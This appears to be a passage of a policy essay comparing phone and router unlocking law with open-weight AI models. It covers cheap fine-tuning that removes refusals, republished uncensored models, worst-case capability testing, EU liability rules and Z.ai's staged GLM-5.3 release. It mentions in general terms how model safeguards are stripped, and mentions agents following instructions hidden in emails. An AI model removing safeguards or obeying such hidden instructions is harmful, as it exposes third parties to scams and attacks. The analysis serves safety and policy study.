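Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that filtering training data is ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, but that it may also reduce useful abilities. They see a key gap in the evidence on how well all these methods work in the real world. Tse and colleagues (2026) call filtering one of the most durable defences available and recommend combining it with others.

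Researchers are also trying to confine a hazardous ability to a separate part of a model's weights during training. The developer could then delete that part from the public version and keep it for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues cite work on this with models of up to 5 billion weights. The method might eventually help with skills that have both good and bad uses, but the developer would still have to decide, for example, where ordinary programming ends and hacking begins.

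### What counts as durable

Protections on a phone or a model can be useful without being unbreakable. It is hard to decide how much resistance is enough, though, and the number of training steps a model's protections can withstand is a poor guide. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more.

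They think obtaining good training material could be a more serious obstacle. The research dataset they used for retraining, which was designed to be fairly harmless, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make along with its related tests. They suggest that collecting good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expertise, and that the expertise to assemble genuinely dangerous material may be much harder to obtain. But nobody knows how good the material would have to be, and the obstacle would largely disappear if somebody published it.

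Protections must be stronger still if users can share modified models. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users from skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and warn that a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. If the work costs $10,000 and 10,000 people download the result, that is $1 each. A defence that would stop 99% of users may protect very little if one of the remaining 1% is willing to share the modified model.

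Fewer people may be willing to publish a model trained to help with dangerous biology than one trained not to refuse requests. People who publish uncensored models have a large audience and can defend their work as a matter of free choice. Someone who taught a model to help with biological weapons would have a much weaker defence, and hosting sites would have a clearer reason to remove the model. Bengio and colleagues think removal from the main sites is a significant barrier for casual misusers, though not for determined ones.

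Some developers test what happens when the protections fail, rather than relying on them to last. For OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of biological risk. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test before release.

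Thinking Machines has since done something similar with its Inkling models. It says that refusals cannot be a durable safeguard for open weights, so it trained versions that complied with harmful requests. These versions gave no more help with dangerous tasks than open-weight models that people could already download. This test is more demanding than checking that a model refuses, but the result depends on how hard the developer tries to make the model dangerous. The test also becomes harder to pass as models improve, and Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

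An attacker also needs only as much effort as the easiest way around a defence requires. If an equally capable unfiltered model is available, someone who wants the missing knowledge can download that instead. Filtering would deter far more people if all the developers of the most capable open-weight models did it.

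## Which rules for phones carry over to open-weight models?

Most of the rules that make unlocked phones acceptable work only partly for open-weight models. Warnings and waiting periods can stop people from harming themselves by mistake, but they don't protect others from someone who downloads a model to attack them. Phone makers can change their policy with a software update, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. The most useful precedent is a US dispute over Wi-Fi routers, which ended with regulators protecting only the radio settings that affect other people. Nobody has found a part of a model that can be locked separately in the same way, so the most important decisions come before release. European law places few duties on people who remove a model's safeguards.

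### The right to unlock

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 generally prohibits Americans from breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software on a phone they own. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the head of the US Copyright Office. In July 2010 the Librarian exempted people who jailbreak a phone to run lawfully obtained apps. The Librarian added tablets in 2015, voice assistants in 2018 and routers in 2021, and in October 2024 renewed these exemptions until October 2027.

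Apple opposed the 2010 exemption for jailbreaking, arguing among other things that a hacker could use a jailbroken phone to disable a mobile phone tower, which would harm people other than the phone's owner. But the Copyright Office had to decide whether jailbreaking wronged Apple as a copyright owner, and it concluded that Apple's objections had little to do with copyright. The exemption settled the dispute between phone owners and manufacturers, but left other laws to deal with the risks to other people.

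It is also narrow. It protects owners who break the lock but not people who distribute tools for doing so, and manufacturers don't have to make unlocking possible.

In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a similar exemption to let them bypass protections on AI models when studying bias and other harms. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The office accepted that the research was important, but found that the main obstacles were companies' terms of service and account bans, which a copyright exemption would not remove. It suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

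That decision matters mainly for closed models. Researchers who download an open-weight model don't have to break a lock or risk losing an account, and the developer's licence already gives them the permission to modify it that phone owners needed an exemption to get.

### Policies that can change and copies that cannot

Because the law leaves unlocking to manufacturers, their policies have diverged. In 2025, Samsung removed the option and Xiaomi cut its limit to one phone per account holder a year. Google has kept unlocking available and extended it to its new Googlebook laptops, which run an Android-based system. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Googlebooks have unlockable bootloader support, and there's also good news for Magisk* that a Google support document confirms the laptops can be unlocked, and that a popular rooting tool will support them. Unlocking a Googlebook has the same drawbacks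 as unlocking a phone.

Samsung made its change through a software update, so people who installed it could lose an option their phone had when they bought it. Google could do the same if it comes to regret its policy on laptops. A developer who regrets publishing a model's weights can only keep its next model closed or publish it on stricter terms.

### Warnings, waiting and consent

Bonggolto (2026), in *Android's sideloading freedom is about to get a lot more complicated worldwide*, reported that people who want to install an unverified Android app in 2027, meaning one whose developer's identity Google has not confirmed, will have to go through extra steps and wait 24 hours. Google designed the process to resist pressure from scammers, who may call a victim, pose as a bank and talk them through installing malware. The wait gives the victim time to hang up and ask somebody else.

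This kind of friction works because the person who has to wait is also the person it protects. Some risks from open-weight models also fall on the person who would be delayed. A download page could carry a warning that an altered model rarely refuses requests, or that an agent built on it might follow instructions hidden in an email. Fine-tuning software could display a notice that harmless training sometimes weakens refusals, and offer to test the model again. This would take an honest developer a few minutes and could prevent accidents that many developers don't know can happen.

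Friction, such as warnings and waiting periods, does very little against deliberate misuse, because a criminal who has to wait 24 hours for a model will wait. Every owner who unlocks a phone's bootloader sees the warning and loses the data on it, whereas one person can click through all of a model's warnings and then publish a copy that has none.

A deeper problem with informed consent is that the user of an uncensored model can accept the risk of bad advice, but cannot accept the risk of a convincing scam email on a stranger's behalf. A clearer warning does not help the stranger, who never sees it.

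### Letting services refuse

A bank that refuses rooted phones can protect itself without controlling what people do with those phones. Online services could treat AI agents similarly. A shop might let an agent make purchases only if the agent's host can prove which model it runs. Secure hardware at the hosting company could sign a statement containing the hash of the model's weights, and the shop could check that hash against a list of models it accepts.

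This would have the same drawback as Google's integrity checks, which reject phones running GrapheneOS. The shop would turn away a harmless model fine-tuned for Icelandic and accept an unmodified model that behaves badly. It could still be useful where an agent needs the service's cooperation, for example to open an account or move money.

Most of the attacks that worry people don't need any such cooperation. The recipient of a scam email cannot demand a certificate from the model that wrote it, and someone breaking into a hospital's network is trying to get around its checks. Tse and colleagues describe methods for tracing an altered model back to its original, which might give investigators some help. But people with enough skill can defeat these methods, and the methods help mostly after the harm has happened.

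### Locking only what endangers others

The dispute over routers began with interference to airport weather radar, which warns pilots of dangerous winds. Some Wi-Fi equipment shares radio frequencies with this radar, and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had traced interference to equipment running on the wrong settings. In 2014 it required manufacturers of equipment using these frequencies to stop people from changing the software in ways that took the radio outside its approved limits.

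Many enthusiasts replace their router's software for the same reasons that phone owners install LineageOS. In its 2015 guidance, the FCC asked manufacturers to explain how they prevented people from installing third-party software, and named DD-WRT, a popular example. The cheapest way to comply was to lock the whole router. Programmers and security experts objected that volunteers often fixed flaws that manufacturers had not. In November 2015 the FCC revised the guidance to clarify that it applied only to changes to the radio.

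TP-Link had already reacted by blocking third-party software on routers sold in the United States, while Linksys kept the radio settings separate on some models so that owners could replace the rest of the software. In August 2016 TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle a case about routers that could transmit above the permitted power. As part of the settlement, it agreed to work on allowing third-party software again.

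The FCC's final position let owners change anything that affected mainly themselves and kept only the radio locked, because it could interfere with aircraft safety. This is the best model for a rule on open weights, but it depends on being able to separate the radio from the rest of the device.

A language model has no equivalent of the radio settings. Filtering hazardous biology out of the training data comes closest, because it leaves most of the model's uses unaffected. But filtering works much less well for hacking, and users with the right material can undo it, whereas Linksys could keep its radio settings out of the owner's reach.

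Some safeguards may have to be outside the model. Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order, to keep people from using AI to engineer dangerous organisms. These checks work whichever model a customer has used, including copies that nobody can recall. Hackers don't all have to go through a comparable supplier, so protection against hacking depends more on fixing software quickly.

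### When a modifier becomes a provider

If the tools for phones cannot stop harmful changes, the law could at least make the people who change a model responsible for it. The EU's AI Act does this only for very large changes.

The Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document how the model works, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on who counts as a provider. According to *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the computing needed to train the original.

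Removing refusals takes nowhere near that much. A common approximation for the computing needed to train a language model is:

operations = 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set fixed thresholds of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

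The computing threshold makes sense as protection for small businesses. A clinic that adapts a model to its own records should not have to document all of the original training. Even above the threshold, a modifier's duties cover only the modification. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of danger, since a few hours of training can remove safeguards that took months to develop.

It is uncertain whether regulators could use the broader "significant change" test against someone who strips the safeguards from a highly capable model with little computing. The Commission's guidelines leave room for this because they treat the one-third figure as indicative. Its *General FAQ* leaves less room, because it describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the figure.

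Below the threshold, responsibility seems to stay with the original provider, even though someone else made the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers this because the guidelines don't address the point. It also finds an exception for anyone who puts the modified model on the market under their own name or trademark. That could matter for uncensored models, which people often publish under new names, but it would be hard to justify treating every hobbyist's upload as a commercial brand. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

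Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the EU AI Act's duties, unless the model has systemic risk. An article on LexBlog lists the conditions, which include letting anyone use the model for any purpose, change it and pass it on. Developers can still take reasonable safety measures, such as verifying who downloads the model, without necessarily losing the exemption.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use formal powers if voluntary compliance falls short. This approach works better with a few large developers than with thousands of Hugging Face users.

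### Who pays when a modified product causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that its manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as the manufacturer of the modified product.

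This rule assigns responsibility sensibly for phones. An owner who installs LineageOS for personal use supplies nothing to anyone. A business that installs another operating system on used phones and sells them might become liable if the change is substantial and makes the phones unsafe. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which should protect most volunteers. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for defects in the whole product.

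The table applies both laws to some typical cases involving models. The answers are likely outcomes rather than settled law.

| Who | Provider of the modified model under the AI Act? | Liable under the new directive? |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist who removes refusals and shares the model free | Probably not | Probably not, without a commercial activity |
| Company that fine-tunes a model and sells a medical chatbot | Usually not | Yes, if a defect in the chatbot injures a patient |
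| Company that sells access to an uncensored model | Usually not | Possibly, if a court finds the service defective |
| Original developer, for a change it did not make | No, though it may keep duties for the original | Probably not, if the change caused the defect |

The directive also leaves out most of the harm that people fear from uncensored models. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses or damage to data that people use professionally. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam therefore has no claim under it, nor does a company whose files an attacker destroys. They may have claims under national law, mainly against the criminal, who is often hard to find. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

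Shifting liability works when the responsible person can be identified and has a business and money. So it could make companies that sell uncensored models more careful, but it can do little about an anonymous account that gives a model away.

### What the licences disclaim

Most open-weight licences are meant to shift risk to the user. The MIT licence, for example, provides software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the author's liability for damage. These terms resemble a phone maker's warning that owners unlock at their own risk. They may well be enforceable between a developer and a user, but they do not bind a victim who never accepted the licence. The new directive also prevents manufacturers from using contract terms to exclude liability to people their products injure.

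Some developers' licences prohibit harmful uses. Z.ai's older GLM-4 licence, as summarised by the site CanIRunAIModel, bans generating illegal or harmful content. Such bans are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use even though Meta's licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues add that restrictions often disappear when people upload modified versions. In the United States, copyright may not protect a model's weights, because an automated process produces them, and a licence is much weaker without copyright.

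Z.ai has largely given up on such restrictions. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, the model's licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. Companies that sell access to models and have a combined revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash is under the plain MIT licence.

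Z.ai's review requirement makes some sense, because the largest hosts serve the most people and can add filters and monitoring. But Z.ai decides what the review involves, which gives it bargaining power over cloud companies much larger than itself. The requirement also doesn't cover a criminal gang running the model on rented machines.

### How Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 shows that a developer can delay a release on safety grounds while it still controls the weights. Baptista and Chen quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on those grounds before.

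1. On 14 August Z.ai announced the model and gave access to a selected group of partners, with plans to widen the group gradually. It said that the most sensitive hacking functions would be only for verified users.
2. For two weeks, it carried out extra safety tests and worked on its safeguards, which included screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work.
3. On the evening of 28 August it announced that anyone could download the weights, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). noze dates their publication to 25 August, perhaps because the files went online before the announcement.
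4. By 2 September Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of the Flash version. One outside group's compressed copies of the full model had another 74,544.

The delay let partners look for problems while Z.ai could still fix them for everyone, and it let defenders start using the model before attackers had it. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. According to Axios, the company claimed that GLM models had already found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity.

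Two weeks is enough time to find many flaws but not to get the fixes to everyone. Even the roughly four months between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights may have been too short for organisations that update slowly.

Some of the safeguards also lasted only as long as the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and contrasts them with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for as long as they use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. A month later, Fasano and colleagues found that the refusals that came with the weights were weak.

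It is also unclear what could have stopped the release. Z.ai set the date in advance and, in its reported statements, didn't mention any test result that would have made it withhold the weights. A fixed delay gives defenders a head start regardless of the test results, but it works as a safety check only if the developer would withhold a model that failed to meet a set standard.

### Bans, openness and graduated release

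Some people would rather prevent such releases altogether. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites a source close to the Trump administration who said that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese AI companies with sanctions over a complaint that Moonshot had copied American models' abilities by training on their answers. That complaint is about intellectual property, not safety.

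OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the safety argument in August, warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to the launch page for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so the warning also suits its business, though it could still be correct.

A national ban would have trouble stopping criminals, who would keep their copies or download new ones from abroad, while American hospitals and software companies would obey it. Putting a Chinese company on the US sanctions list could restrict its access to American technology, but would not delete any weights. Uren opposes an outright ban because open-weight models are cheap, keep sensitive data in-house and have proved useful for defence. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, GLM-5.2 helped the company analyse more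 than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Controls in the developer's country would be more effective because they apply before anyone has a copy. Uren reported that China was considering export restrictions on new open-weight models, and suspected that frequent releases of highly capable models were coming to an end. Such releases continued at least until November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

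Andrew Ng defends openness in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). He accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests, but he would emphasize responsible use more than making the tool safe, since a tool such as a hammer can help or harm depending on who holds it. He accuses some companies of stoking fear to get rules that hurt their open competitors. Z.ai makes a related case for sharing defensive tools widely, arguing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces".

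The comparison with hammers is weaker than it looks. Society can rely on people to use hammers responsibly because each hammer does limited damage and the police can often find whoever swung it. Neither is true of a privately run model. Ng's point about competition is stronger, because a rule written by the leading closed developers could easily protect their market more than it protects the public.

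Özcan and colleagues, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, propose that developers release a model more openly only as evidence grows that they can manage its risks, rather than choosing between open and closed. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that releases are safe, since the first clear evidence of danger might come after a dangerous model is public.

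Tse and colleagues' framework of November 2026 turns a similar idea into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts access, for instance to approved researchers or users of a hosted service. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. The developer has to consider what the model can do, who could use or modify it, and how well society could cope. The framework sets stricter limits for open models than for closed ones because the provider of a closed model can still intervene later. Models well below the best available need only light checks.

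A rule that judges each model by its abilities can allow weaker models and restrict stronger ones, while a blanket ban blocks both. In July, US and UK government testers found that Kimi K3 could not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. Such a rule could have allowed Kimi K3 and still held back a later model that did much better.

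The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but Z.ai helped write the framework and so was judging its own model. By the framework's own standard, the danger of GLM-5.3 without its refusals matters most, because the green zone also covers modified versions. According to the framework, small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

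Graduated release has the strongest case of these positions, because it puts the decision at the last point where anyone can still change it. Its main weakness is that it is still voluntary in most places. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A phone maker that locks its bootloaders protects its own customers whatever its competitors do, but a careful AI developer protects very few people if a competitor publishes an equally capable model soon afterwards.
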